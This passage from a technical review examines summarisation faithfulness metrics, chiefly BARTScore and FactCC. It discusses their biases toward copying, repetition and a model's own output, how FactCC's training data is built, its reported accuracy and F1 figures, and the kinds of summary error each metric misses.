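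This analysis provides little evidence about how well BARTScore measures faithfulness, because the human scores in REALSumm measure content coverage, meaning how many of the reference's facts appear in the summary. Yuan and colleagues say they use the summary-to-reference direction for such data. If they did so here, BART read the summary and scored the reference, so copying from the article could not have raised the score in the way it does in the source-to-summary direction. Moving to abstractive systems doesn't remove the problem of copying either, since these systems still differ in how much they copy.

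Repetition can raise the score too. He et al. repeatedly appended the last four words of each reference summary to its end. The source-to-summary score fell from −1.376 to −1.486 with ten copies, but rose to −1.224 with twenty and −1.091 with thirty. The decoder predicts a phrase more easily the more often it has appeared. The first few copies are still hard to predict, which probably explains the initial fall. He et al. recommend reporting a count of repeated four-word sequences alongside the score, which would reveal the repetition.

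### Summaries from the same model

A BART summariser generates a summary by searching for text that has a high probability given the article. BARTScore computes the same kind of probability, so when the same model is used for generating and scoring, its own summaries have a built-in advantage.

He et al. fine-tuned two sizes of BART and two of T5 on CNN/DM, generated summaries with each model, and used each model to score all four sets of summaries in the source-to-summary direction.

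| Summaries by | Scored by BART-base | Scored by BART-large | Scored by T5-small | Scored by T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | **−0.270** | −0.357 | −0.359 | −0.335 |
| BART-large | −0.361 | **−0.278** | −0.397 | −0.344 |
| T5-small | −0.367 | −0.390 | **−0.227** | −0.331 |
| T5-base | −0.392 | −0.389 | −0.362 | **−0.226** |

Every model gives its own summaries the highest score, by a margin of 0.08 to 0.13. The four scorers therefore each rank a different system first, and at most one of those systems can be the best. He et al. conclude that the bias extends to other sizes of the same model, but their figures support this only weakly. BART-large scores BART-base's summaries 0.03 above the higher-scoring T5 set, but for the other three scorers the gap between families is below 0.01, and T5-small scores BART-base's summaries slightly above T5-base's.

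Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, ran a larger version of this experiment with 20 models that each wrote and scored summaries. Six were BART models in two sizes, either without fine-tuning or fine-tuned on CNN/DM or XSum. On 500 articles from each dataset, the models tended to inflate the scores of their own summaries. The effect was stronger when the writer and scorer had the same size and fine-tuning, and stronger in the source-to-summary direction than in comparisons with a reference.

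The size of the bias is hard to judge because Liu and colleagues rescaled each model's scores so that the set of summaries it scored highest got 1 and the set it scored lowest got 0. A small difference in the original scores can therefore look the same as a large one. GPT-based scorers also rated BART's summaries highly, so some of BART's advantage must come from something other than self-preference.

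Length may mislead BARTScore. Most of the BART scorers gave higher scores to longer summaries. The exceptions were those fine-tuned on XSum, where each summary is a single sentence. The preference for length is surprising because BARTScore averages over tokens, but copying may explain it. BART without fine-tuning wrote some of the longest summaries, and it probably copied much of the article, since it was originally trained to reconstruct its input.

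Human ratings don't show how much of a BART scorer's preference for BART summaries is unfair. On a set of CNN/DM summaries rated by experts, BART averaged 4.57 out of 5 and T5 averaged 4.52, so the preference is not clearly wrong. Liu and colleagues consider their human-rated samples too small for a firm conclusion.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduces four prominent studies of self-preference and attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to the evaluators' uncertainty, leaving much less evidence of real bias. This finding concerns language models acting as judges. It applies only partly to BARTScore, because BARTScore computes a probability directly and the summariser was searching for text that makes this probability high. Still, a high score for a model's own text can partly reflect real quality, and neither He nor Liu and their colleagues fully separate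 quality from bias.

The simplest precaution is to avoid scoring a system with the model it is built on, as Liu and colleagues advise. Similarly, He and colleagues warn against using a BART-based score alone to choose between BART and T5 systems, and suggest adding a metric that uses references. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) proposes keeping one model family for evaluation only, but notes that different families often share training data. Its preferred solution is to combine several evaluators and leave out any related to the system under test.

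Self-preference may also contribute to BARTScore's weak results on XSum. One of the standard XSum test sets consists entirely of summaries by a fine-tuned BART, so a BART scorer may assign high probability even to their errors.

### Small errors

A single wrong name changes only one or two of the terms in BARTScore's average. He et al. tested whether BARTScore detects such errors. They damaged CNN/DM reference summaries in 18 ways, ten affecting fluency and eight affecting consistency, and increased the damage in steps of roughly 5% of the text. A metric passed only if its average score fell at every step.

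The consistency errors included negated sentences, irrelevant sentences, and switched names, nouns and verbs. For example, switching names could turn "She went to an office in Boston and talked about Paris" into "She went to an office in Paris and talked about Boston." Source-to-summary BARTScore passed all eight consistency tests, so it is sensitive to inserted errors.

But the tests are easy because they compare a summary with a damaged copy of itself, which keeps the source, style and most of the wording the same, and because they average the results over many summaries. Someone using BARTScore to find bad summaries has to compare texts that differ in source, style and wording. On the court judgments, replacing words with synonyms lowered the score by the equivalent of about 0.8 on the log scale. In the invented example from earlier, a wrong name lowered the score of a sixty-token summary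 by only 0.07.

Random errors are also easier to detect than the ones summarisers make. A randomly switched name is often implausible, whereas a summariser's mistake was probable enough for it to generate. This may be why Koh et al. found BARTScore weak on entity errors in real summaries, although it passed the name-switching test. He et al. acknowledge that their artificial errors do not represent real ones well.

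Source-to-summary BARTScore failed only one test, truncation, in which He et al. cut off the end of the summary. They count the result as a fault because the summary loses information. But there is little reason for a measure of faithfulness to fall in this case, since a shorter summary makes fewer claims. He et al. recommend also reporting the summary-to-reference score, which falls when content is removed. However, the paraphrase-trained version of that score failed the test in which they switched the order of sentences.

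Scoring each sentence separately would make small errors easier to see. If the sixty-token summary had three sentences of equal length, the wrong name would lower its own sentence's score by 0.20. Averaging the three scores would shrink the effect to 0.07 again, so a reader would need to look at the lowest-scoring sentence, though that sentence could be faithful and score low because of its unusual wording.

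### Long sources

BART accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so BARTScore ignores most of a long document. Bishop and colleagues tested LongDocFACTScore on medical papers averaging about 3,200 tokens and on a second set, mostly physics papers, averaging about 6,500. BART can process roughly a third of a typical paper in the first set and a sixth of one in the second. LongDocFACTScore instead searches the whole paper for passages that resemble each summary sentence.

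For each field, Bishop and colleagues took 15 papers and had three systems summarise them. Three experts per field judged three sentences from each summary. They also used LongEval, an existing set of 40 rated summaries of medical papers. They measured each metric's agreement with the human ratings using Kendall's tau, the share of summary pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the ratings minus the share it puts in the opposite order.

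| Test set | Summaries | BARTScore | LongDocFACTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 45 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Physics papers | 45 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| LongEval | 40 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Ignoring ties, a rise from 0.39 to 0.61 means the metric orders about 80% of pairs correctly instead of 70%. FactCC's correlations on the same three sets were slightly negative, between −0.06 and −0.14.

The gains on the first two sets are probably inflated. The experts judged each sentence against two short passages rather than the whole paper, and the researchers had selected those passages with a similarity search much like the one inside LongDocFACTScore. If the search missed the evidence for a claim, both the experts and the metric would tend to mark the claim as unsupported. In LongEval, the annotators considered the whole article, and the gain was only 0.07. ROUGE-2, which only counts shared word pairs,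 reached 0.26 on that set, close to LongDocFACTScore's 0.29.

The number of passages per sentence matters little. On the two new sets combined, tau was 0.44 for plain BARTScore, 0.605 with one passage per sentence, 0.61 with the standard three, and 0.575 with every passage in the paper. With more passages, a false claim is more likely to be matched to one that makes it look probable, which could explain the slight decline. Using three passages is also much faster than using all of them, taking 8 seconds for 15 summaries instead of 134. Plain BARTScore took 1 second. On short news articles, LongDocFACTScore performed about as well as BARTScore, so the method seems to lose little accuracy where truncation isn't a problem.

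Retrieval does not fix BARTScore's other weaknesses. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that LongDocFACTScore still favours extractive summaries. Mujahid and colleagues used the same retrieval method throughout their stress test, so the drop under rewording occurred even though the metric could draw on the whole document.

Retrieval also works poorly when the evidence for a claim is spread across a document. A sentence that sums up a whole story may have no single passage that supports it. Mujahid and colleagues found that BARTScore fell sharply on the court judgments and the science fiction for claims that resembled many parts of the source, which they take as a sign of scattered evidence. When they added two sentences on either side of each retrieved sentence, the average score rose only from 0.15 to 0.16 for the court summaries and stayed at 0.03 for the science fiction summaries.

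## How FactCC is trained and makes its decision

FactCC learns from about a million labelled claims, half of them with an error that a script inserted, whereas BARTScore's training data contains no labelled errors. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used artificial errors because no training data existed for the task and human labels were too expensive. They tried crowdsourcing, but the workers agreed too rarely for the labels to be reliable. They also cite an earlier study that needed twelve judgments per example to reach an agreement (kappa) of 0.75, which would mean twelve million judgments for a million claims.

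Existing datasets for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, mostly pair single sentences. But a summary sentence may merge several passages of an article or depend on a name that appears two sentences before the "he" that refers to it. FactCC therefore checks each summary sentence against the whole document.

They also studied the mistakes that summarisers made at the time. Most involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns, while wrong negations and common-sense errors were less frequent. The script imitates all but the common-sense errors.

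### Generating the training data

The script needs only a collection of articles, without summaries or labels. It works as follows:

1. It picks a random sentence from an article. This becomes a claim with the label "consistent", since the article contains it word for word.
2. It paraphrases the sentence by back-translation, using Google's translation service to turn it into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and then back into English. The result is also labelled "consistent".
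3. It makes altered copies of both versions, each with a swapped name, number or pronoun or a changed negation. These are labelled "inconsistent".
4. It adds noise by randomly repeating or deleting words, and leaves the label as it was.

In an invented example, an article about a museum mentions its director, Anna Reyes, its architect, Tom Hale, and its 30 rooms.

| Step | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
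| Sampled sentence | Anna Reyes said her museum was closed for 14 months. | Consistent |
| Back-translation | Anna Reyes said that her museum had been closed for 14 months. | Consistent |
| Entity swap | Tom Hale said her museum was closed for 14 months. | Inconsistent |
| Number swap | Anna Reyes said her museum was closed for 30 months. | Inconsistent |
| Pronoun swap | Anna Reyes said his museum was closed for 14 months. | Inconsistent |
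| Negation | Anna Reyes said her museum wasn't closed for 14 months. | Inconsistent |
| Noise | Anna Reyes said her museum was was closed for 14 months. | Consistent, as before |

The script makes the same four changes to the back-translated sentence, producing, for example, "Tom Hale said that her museum had been closed for 14 months." Without these altered claims, every back-translated claim would be consistent, and the classifier could learn to recognise the style of machine translation instead of checking the facts.

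To swap names and numbers, a tagging program finds them in the claim and the article, and the script replaces one from the claim with another from the article. The inserted errors are therefore mostly intrinsic. The paper groups people, places and institutions together, so some swaps are absurd. In one of its examples, the football coach Guy Luzon becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux". The paper also groups numbers with dates, although the code that Kryściński and colleagues released swaps dates separately. For pronouns, the script substitutes another of the same grammatical type, such as "your" for "his". To change the negation, it adds "not" or "n't" after an auxiliary verb such as "was", or removes an existing one.

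The training data includes noise because summarisers of that period often repeated or dropped words, and the team didn't want FactCC to treat this as a factual error.

Nobody checks the labels, so some must be wrong. A random deletion could remove the "not" that the script has just added, and back-translation can shift the meaning. In the paper's example of a consistent paraphrase, "the picture" becomes "photos" and bribery "charges" become "allegations". A strict reader might object to either change. Still, a small share of bad labels probably does little harm among a million examples.

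The final training set, built from CNN/DM articles, has 1,003,355 examples, of which 50.2% are inconsistent. This even split is a little surprising. Zhang points out in *A Close Examination of Factual Correctness Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization* that one sampled sentence can produce up to ten claims, two consistent and eight inconsistent. Most news sentences contain more than one thing to swap or negate, so the procedure should produce more inconsistent claims than consistent ones. The team probably balanced the two classes afterwards, but the FactCC paper does not describe such a step.

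### The classifier and its input limit

FactCC is a fine-tuned version of BERT, a pre-trained model that has an encoder but no decoder. Kryściński and colleagues used the smaller of the two standard sizes, which has 110 million parameters. The input consists of an opening marker, the article, a separator, the claim and a final separator. BERT computes a vector for every token, and FactCC uses only the vector of the opening marker, $\mathbf{h}$, which can draw on everything in the article and the claim. A single layer with weights $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ turns it into two numbers, one for each label, and these give a probability:

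$$(z_{\text{con}}, z_{\text{inc}})=W\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b},\qquad p(\text{consistent})=\frac{e^{z_{\text{con}}}}{e^{z_{\text{con}}}+e^{z_{\text{inc}}}}$$

FactCC assigns whichever label has the higher probability, so it has a built-in cut-off at 0.5, which BARTScore lacks. It also doesn't average over tokens, so a single wrong name can change the label of a long claim as easily as that of a short one, provided the classifier has learned to detect the error.

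The team trained FactCC for ten passes through the data, which took about 23 hours on eight graphics cards. They made limited use of human labels, picking the best checkpoint with 931 claims they had labelled by hand.

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, which the article and the claim must share. The Hugging Face page *FactCC factuality prediction model* offers an updated version of the released model. The code on that page cuts the end of the article to fit the limit and keeps the whole claim. CNN/DM articles average 664 words by Zhang's count, and many words take up more than one token, so an article of average length loses at least a quarter of its text. FactCC can't use any evidence in the part that is cut.

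The limit may affect training too. The script samples sentences from anywhere in an article, including the part that BERT cannot read. A claim from that part would carry the label "consistent" although nothing in the input supported it. The paper doesn't say whether the team removed such examples.

Koh and colleagues avoided BERT's input limit by replacing it with Longformer, a similar model that accepts longer inputs, and retraining the classifier. The retrieval method that Mujahid and colleagues used for BARTScore would also work, since it can be used with any metric. But it would lose some of the context that the document-level design was meant to provide, because a retrieved passage may leave out the sentence that explains a pronoun.

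### FactCCX and its highlights

FactCC's label doesn't show what is wrong with a claim, so a second version of the model, FactCCX, adds outputs that mark the part of the article that should support the claim and the part of the claim that may be wrong. It predicts where each of these spans starts and ends. The training data for these outputs takes no extra work to make, because the script records which sentence it sampled and which words it changed.

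One test article reports that the blues musician B.B. King had left hospital. Angela Moore, a publicist, said he was at home with his grandchildren. A summariser turned this into "Angela Moore was back home resting and enjoying time with his grandchildren." FactCCX correctly labelled the claim inconsistent and marked a span in both the article and the claim.

Kryściński and colleagues tested whether such highlights help people. They took 100 claims from their test set, half of them inconsistent, and had three crowd workers judge each one. Only some of the workers saw the highlights.

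| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per claim | 225 seconds | 178 seconds |
| Agreement between workers (kappa) | 0.157 | 0.253 |

The work went 21% faster with the highlights. The paper reports a 38% rise in agreement, but this is the difference divided by the higher figure. Measured from the starting value, as is usual, the rise is 61%. Agreement was still low even with the highlights, well below the 0.58 in FRANK.

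Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgments, because wrong highlights from FactCCX could lead all three workers to the same mistake. The paper does not report whether accuracy improved. In a separate check, workers marked the relevant spans without seeing the model's. About 65% of the model's spans lay entirely inside the human ones, in both the article and the claim. Of the responses from workers who had seen the highlights, 92% rated the article highlights at least somewhat helpful, and 81% rated the claim highlights that way. Zhang writes that the span selection fails in almost all cases, but gives no figures.

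### The test on 503 claims

For the main test, Kryściński and colleagues collected CNN/DM summaries from ten systems, split them into sentences and labelled 503 of these themselves, leaving out sentences too garbled to read. In *SUMMAC*, a comparison of consistency checkers, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) expect these labels to differ in quality from crowdsourced ones because the labellers know how summarisers fail, but there is no figure for annotator agreement to confirm this.

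Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2020) compared FactCC with two other classifiers built on the same BERT model. One was trained on MNLI, a large NLI dataset, and the other on FEVER, a dataset of claims checked against Wikipedia. The researchers reported two versions of the results, one in a 2019 preprint and the other in a 2020 EMNLP conference paper with the same title.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, 2019 | Balanced accuracy, 2020 | F1, 2019 | F1, 2020 |
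|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on MNLI | 51.51% | 51.39% | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| BERT trained on FEVER | 52.07% | 52.07% | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| FactCC | 74.15% | 72.65% | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| FactCCX | 72.88% | 72.88% | 0.50 | 0.87 |

In both versions, the MNLI and FEVER models have a balanced accuracy barely better than guessing, and FactCC scores more than 20 points higher. FactCC's balanced accuracy fell by 1.5 points between versions, probably because of a correction to the data. According to the repository's notes, the team fixed some test examples whose file paths were misaligned and recomputed the results. A copy of the notes at Ecosyste.ms dates this to 27 January 2020. The correction may not fully explain the drop, since the FactCCX and FEVER figures did not change.

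FactCC's F1 score was far higher than the MNLI model's in 2019, but the two were level in 2020. This apparent contradiction almost certainly comes from a change in what F1 measures, which matters because so few of the claims contain errors.

Laban and colleagues put the share of consistent claims in FactCC's hand-labelled data at 85%. For the 503 test claims, the exact split follows from Zhang's run of the released FactCCX, which had a plain accuracy of 86.48% and a balanced accuracy of 72.88%. Those figures imply these counts:

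| | FactCCX: consistent | FactCCX: inconsistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent claims | 401 | 40 | 441 |
| Inconsistent claims | 28 | 34 | 62 |

A program that called every claim consistent would be right on 441 of 503 claims, or 88%. That is a higher accuracy than FactCCX's, but the program would catch no errors, and its balanced accuracy would be 50%. FactCCX is right on 91% of the consistent claims and 55% of the inconsistent ones.

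F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the aim is to catch errors, precision is the share of flagged claims that are inconsistent (34 of 74), and recall is the share of inconsistent claims that FactCCX flags (34 of 62). This gives an F1 of 0.50, which matches the 2019 figure. The 2020 figures look like micro F1, which pools the decisions on both classes and equals accuracy when every claim gets one of two labels. The code on the Hugging Face page for reproducing the test also uses micro F1. This would explain how the MNLI model can score 0.86 while catching almost no errors. The change from 0.51 to 0.86 is therefore not an improvement in FactCC, and the 2019 figure is more informative.

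On this test, FactCCX misses 28 of the 62 errors, and 40 of its 74 warnings are false alarms. Its balanced accuracy is a rough estimate because the test has only 62 inconsistent claims. Catching one more error would raise it by 0.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 79%. The MNLI and FEVER models' results fall well outside this range, but the differences between FactCC and FactCCX, or between the 2019 and 2020 figures, are too small to mean much.

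The comparison with MNLI favours artificial data less than it first appears to. Kryściński and colleagues attribute the weak result to the gap between MNLI's texts and news articles. Laban and colleagues found another cause, that models trained on pairs of sentences do badly on whole documents. They split the article and the summary into sentences, scored every pair with an NLI model, and kept the best-supporting article sentence for each summary sentence. This method reached 83.8% balanced accuracy on FactCC's test set, compared with 75.9% for their own version of FactCC. A variant trained on 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples to combine the pair scores reached 89.5%. *Falsesum* (2022), which proposes another way of generating training data, also reports that MNLI models improve when they check a document sentence by sentence, but not when they only accept longer inputs.

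These NLI models were also newer and trained on more data, so the format explains only part of the difference. Still, the 52% result depended on how the team used MNLI as well as on the data itself.

FactCC did well in a separate test of choosing between a correct and an incorrect sentence, but its balanced accuracy was only 54% on XSum, in a test added in the 2020 paper. In Zhang's test, FactCCX reached 97% on artificial claims like those in its training data, so it had learned to detect errors introduced by the script far better than those made by real summarisers.

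### From claims to summaries and systems

FactCC judges one claim at a time, and its training examples are all single sentences. XSum summaries are also one sentence long, but for longer summaries, users have to combine the results for each sentence.

One way is to run FactCC on each sentence and take the mean for the summary. Averaging over all of a system's summaries then gives a system score. With $N$ summaries, where summary $i$ has $n_i$ sentences and $f_{ij}$ is the result for sentence $j$,

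$$F_{\text{system}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} f_{ij}$$

The result $f_{ij}$ can be a label, 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent, or the probability of "consistent". The choice has little effect on a system's average because the probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, as Zhang found. It matters more for ranking individual claims, since claims with the same label are tied and the probabilities separate many of them only by tiny margins.

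The original FactCC script saved only the labels. Repro's *Kryściński et al. (2019)*, a package that makes the model easier to run, modifies the script to also return a probability, but this is the probability of whichever label FactCC chose. Hugging Face's example output has the same form, with one text labelled incorrect at 0.998 and another labelled correct at 0.879. The average of these two numbers is 0.94, which looks like an excellent score. Converting the first number to the probability that the text is correct, 0.002, lowers the average to 0.44.

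A stricter rule accepts a summary only if every sentence passes, which matches the definition of faithfulness. The two rules can rank systems differently. Suppose systems P and Q each write ten three-sentence summaries, and FactCC flags one sentence in each of six summaries by P and all three sentences in each of three summaries by Q.

| | Sentences that pass | Summaries that pass |
|---|---|---|
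| System P | 24 of 30 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| System Q | 21 of 30 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

P ranks higher by the average, but Q does under the strict rule. The strict rule also produces more false alarms. If FactCC passes 91% of consistent sentences, as FactCCX did in the 503-claim test, and its mistakes are independent, a fully faithful three-sentence summary passes only 75% of the time.

Some users instead enter the whole summary as a single claim. This is simpler, but the training data contains no inputs like this, and a longer claim leaves less room for the article in the model's input.

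Averaging over many claims reduces random noise but leaves FactCC's systematic mistakes in place. If a share $c$ of a system's sentences is consistent, and FactCC makes mistakes at the rates from the 503-claim test, the expected share that passes is

$$0.91\,c+0.45\,(1-c)=0.45+0.46\,c$$

The 0.45 is the share of inconsistent claims that FactCC wrongly labels consistent. A system with 95% consistent sentences would score about 89%, and one with 75% would score about 79%, so FactCC roughly halves the true gap between them. It still ranks the two systems correctly if its error rates are the same for both. The ranking can reverse if FactCC wrongly flags consistent sentences more often for one system, for instance because that system rewords more.

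FactCC scores from different papers may not be comparable, because papers use the name for different versions of the model. *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* (2020) compares summarisers using a FactCC score between 0 and 1, but the score comes from its own rebuilt and retrained version. Laban and colleagues trained their version from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and the version by Koh and colleagues uses Longformer.

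Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, argue that a fair comparison must also consider how much each system copies, since copying is an easy way to stay faithful. They combine a faithfulness score $F$, which can come from FactCC or from people, with a measure of rewording $A$:

$$\mu=\frac{2F+A}{3}$$

One BART summariser was tested at several settings that control copying, with human judgments used for $F$. At the setting with the most copying, 94.8% of the sampled summary sentences were faithful and $\mu$ was 66.5. At the setting with the most rewording, only 76.7% were faithful, but $\mu$ rose to 74.7. The combined score $\mu$ can rise with rewording even when a system makes more errors, so it can't replace $F$ for judging which system is more faithful.

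## What misleads FactCC

FactCC was trained on errors made by four kinds of scripted edit, and its examples of faithful claims were sentences copied from an article or paraphrased by machine. It can therefore miss an error that resembles none of those edits, or reject a faithful claim that doesn't look like a copy.

Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, ran FactCC on its own 503-claim test set and on 504 other CNN/DM claims with human labels, where it made about 154 mistakes. They read 140 of these and classified them by cause, sometimes giving more than one cause for a single claim.

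| Reason | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim omits a detail | 31.4% | Rejects a claim about "Rudd" that leaves out that he is AC/DC's drummer |
| A name takes a different form | 17.0% | Rejects "Ahmed Farouq" where the source sentence has "Farouq" |
| A verb, adjective or noun differs | 12.4% | Accepts that a court ordered a reactor restart, which it had in fact halted |
| Complex paraphrase | 11.8% | Accepts that police stopped a race's leaders, when they had stopped the riders behind |
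| Wrong human label | 9.8% | See below |
| Evidence beyond the input limit | 3.3% | Rejects a claim whose support comes after the first 512 tokens |
| Inference about numbers | 1.3% | Rejects "in 2014" where the source has 31 October 2014 |
| Background knowledge | 0.7% | Rejects "scientists in the US" for scientists at Harvard |
| Other | 12.4% | |

The shares are approximate. The example of a wrong label is a claim that Manchester United's owners had written an account of working with the club's chiefs. Human annotators marked the claim as inconsistent, while FactCC accepted it. According to the source, the owners' former spokesman wrote the account, so the label looks right and FactCC looks wrong.

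### Errors the edits do not cover

Kryściński and colleagues inspected FactCC's mistakes themselves and found that most involved common-sense errors by the summariser. People spot such errors easily, but it is hard to write a rule that produces them, so the training data contains none. One article reports that Nyia Parler, the mother of a quadriplegic man left in the woods, could not yet be extradited. A summariser merged the two people and wrote about a quadriplegic man called Nyia Parler. FactCC's script can replace one name with another, but it can't blend two people's descriptions. (Kryściński and colleagues give this as an example of what summarisers get wrong, and do not report whether FactCC caught it.)

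Chen and colleagues have no category for common sense, and the nearest one, background knowledge, accounts for under 1% of their reasons. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Chen and colleagues counted false alarms as well as missed errors, and some common-sense errors may be among the replaced words or the "other" cases.

Chen and colleagues edited claims automatically to test particular weaknesses on a larger scale. They started from sentences copied from CNN/DM articles, sentences from human-written reference summaries, and the summariser output in FactCC's own test set. The table shows the share of claims that FactCC labelled correctly.

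| Edit | Correct label | Copied sentences | Reference sentences | FactCC's test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Consistent (mixed in the test set) | 72.5% | 40.6% | 86.1% |
| Word replaced by its antonym | Inconsistent | 34.9% | 63.2% | 13.0% |
| Number or date changed | Mixed | 62.0% | 72.6% | 55.2% |
| Name changed | Mixed | 83.3% | 81.6% | 86.6% |
| Clause or phrase removed | Consistent | 68.2% | 36.7% | 75.1% |

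FactCC does best on changed names, which its training data covers thoroughly. It does worse on numbers, even though its training data includes number swaps too. This is probably because Chen and colleagues used harder edits. For example, they rewrote "in 2019" as "two years before 2021", which leaves the claim true but requires arithmetic to check.

FactCC's rejection rates for sentences altered with an antonym overstate how well it detects the change. It rejected 63% of the altered reference sentences but also 59% of the unaltered ones, so the antonym made little difference. Among copied sentences, it rejected 35% with an antonym and 27% without. The 13% in the test set is only slightly above the 9% of consistent claims that FactCCX wrongly rejected there. FactCC's training data contains many sentences reversed by a "not", but evidently this doesn't teach it that replacing "commence" with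 "end" can also reverse a sentence.

A few of these edits make no sense, such as changing "White House" to "black house". But Chen and colleagues checked 50 antonym examples by hand and found that 90% had the right label, so wrong labels can't explain most of the misses.

Results on inserted errors don't always carry over to real ones. Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) show this for other metrics in *GO FIGURE*, though they did not test FactCC. One was FEQA, which generates questions from a summary and compares the answers that the summary and the source give. Its average score on XSum references fell from 27.9 to 15.8 as they inserted up to three wrong names or pronouns per summary. On 250 model-written summaries, however, its scores were almost unrelated to the errors that annotators found (a correlation of 0.04). The antonym test is therefore good evidence that FactCC misses a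 certain kind of error, but it doesn't show how often real summaries contain that kind.

### Faithful claims in new words

FactCC accepted 72.5% of the copied sentences but only 40.6% of the reference sentences. About 78% of the three-word sequences in the reference sentences do not appear in the article. The only paraphrases in FactCC's training data come from back-translation, which mostly keeps a sentence's content and structure. But a person writing a summary may merge two sentences, reorder them or change the passive voice to active.

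Chen and colleagues labelled all the reference sentences consistent without checking each one, so some must contain unsupported facts, but these can't account for most of the gap. They also tested a classifier built on BERT, as FactCC is, but trained on MNLI's sentence pairs. It accepted 76% of the copied sentences and 77% of the reference sentences, so rewording hardly affected it. But it also accepted 60% of the reference sentences with an antonym, compared with 37% for FactCC, so it isn't necessarily the better checker.

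FactCC rejected more than a quarter of the copied sentences, which is odd because copied sentences are the simplest consistent examples in its training data. Its input limit is a likely cause, since the articles in this test average about 779 tokens and many of the copied sentences may come from text past the limit.

Omitted details mislead FactCC for a similar reason. Every consistent claim in the training data is a whole sentence, apart from the occasional randomly deleted word, whereas summarising is largely a matter of leaving things out. Removing a clause or phrase lowered the acceptance rate by about four percentage points for both copied and reference sentences. The drop was larger for summariser output, where FactCC accepted 75% of the shortened claims, compared with roughly 90% of the consistent claims in their original form.

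*TrueTeacher* (Gekhman et al., 2023) measured how closely FactCC's training claims follow their articles. In a random sample of 5,000 claims, copied stretches made up 93% of the average claim, and density, which measures the length of those stretches, averaged 8.2. For summaries by models trained on XSum, the figures were 86% and 2.4. FactCC was therefore trained on few claims as heavily reworded as a modern abstractive summary.

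### Information the source does not contain

Chen and colleagues also tested FactCC on 2,332 claims from XSum summaries, of which 92% were unfaithful. It was right on 77%, which is worse than rejecting every claim. At least 346 of its about 529 mistakes were unfaithful claims that it accepted, since only 183 of the claims were faithful. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to XSum's heavy rewording, but that explanation doesn't fit well, because rewording makes FactCC reject claims, and a rejection is usually correct here.

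Additions are a more likely explanation because they are the most common errors in XSum summaries, whereas the errors in FactCC's training data are mostly intrinsic, meaning that they misstate information from the source.

*Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims* (Marinov, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested how FactCC scores explanations with added sentences. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, explained why political claims were true or false, based on evidence from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Marinov added up to three sentences to each explanation and scored the result with the updated FactCC from Hugging Face. Some added sentences were true but unrelated to the claim, while others were on topic but unsupported by the evidence.

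| Added sentences | Unrelated | On topic but unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| One | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Two | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Three | 0.70 | 0.94 |

FactCC's score is roughly the average probability that a sentence is consistent. FactCC reacted to the unrelated sentences, but the unsupported ones raised its score slightly. Unsupported sentences are more dangerous because readers are also less likely to notice them.

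Part of this leniency comes from how Marinov handled long evidence. He split it into chunks that fit FactCC's input limit and passed a sentence if FactCC classified it as consistent with any chunk. In the 503-claim test, FactCCX accepted 45% of inconsistent claims. At that rate, a false sentence checked against three chunks would pass 83% of the time if the decisions were independent. They wouldn't be fully independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but splitting the source still gives a false sentence more chances to pass. Marinov applied the same rule to the unrelated sentences, though, and FactCC's score fell anyway.

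### Errors between sentences

Pagnoni and colleagues used the FRANK annotations to find which groups of errors each metric detects. They left out one group at a time and recalculated the metric's partial correlation with the human scores. A large drop means much of the metric's agreement with people came from detecting that group.

Of all the metrics tested on FRANK, FactCC was the best at detecting errors within a single statement, such as a wrong person, verb or date, which its swaps and negations imitate. But it could barely detect discourse errors, which are errors between statements. These made up only about 13% of the errors in FRANK, and people often overlook them, so detecting them could not have raised any metric's correlation by much. The test could still show a difference between metrics, since DAE, which checks the grammatical links between words one at a time, did better on discourse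 errors than any other metric.

Pagnoni and colleagues conclude that artificial errors need to go beyond simple pronoun swaps, but that change alone probably wouldn't be enough. In the vaccine example, "They say…" follows a sentence that names no people. FactCC checks the second sentence against the article, which does mention scientists, without taking the first as input. Kryściński and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't handle errors of this kind. To catch them, FactCC would need the rest of the summary as input and training examples whose errors depend on that context.

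The evidence on added information is less clear. FactCC also did well on the group that combines out-of-article errors with garbled grammar, which seems to conflict with its weakness on additions. Yet its correlation was far lower on XSum than on CNN/DM, and Pagnoni and colleagues suggest this is because XSum has many out-of-article errors. FactCC may have done well on the combined group mainly because of the garbled sentences, which made up more than a fifth of the errors by each of the three older systems on CNN/DM.

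Those older systems made the kind of mistake FactCC was designed to detect. Kryściński and colleagues wrote their rules when, by their account, summarisers mostly paraphrased single sentences and short passages. In FRANK, 70% of the errors made by the oldest type of CNN/DM system fell within a single statement and 20% were discourse errors. For BART, which was pre-trained, each group made up 37%. BART's shares are uncertain because they come from only about 60 faulty summaries, but they suggest that newer systems make proportionally fewer of the errors FactCC detects best.

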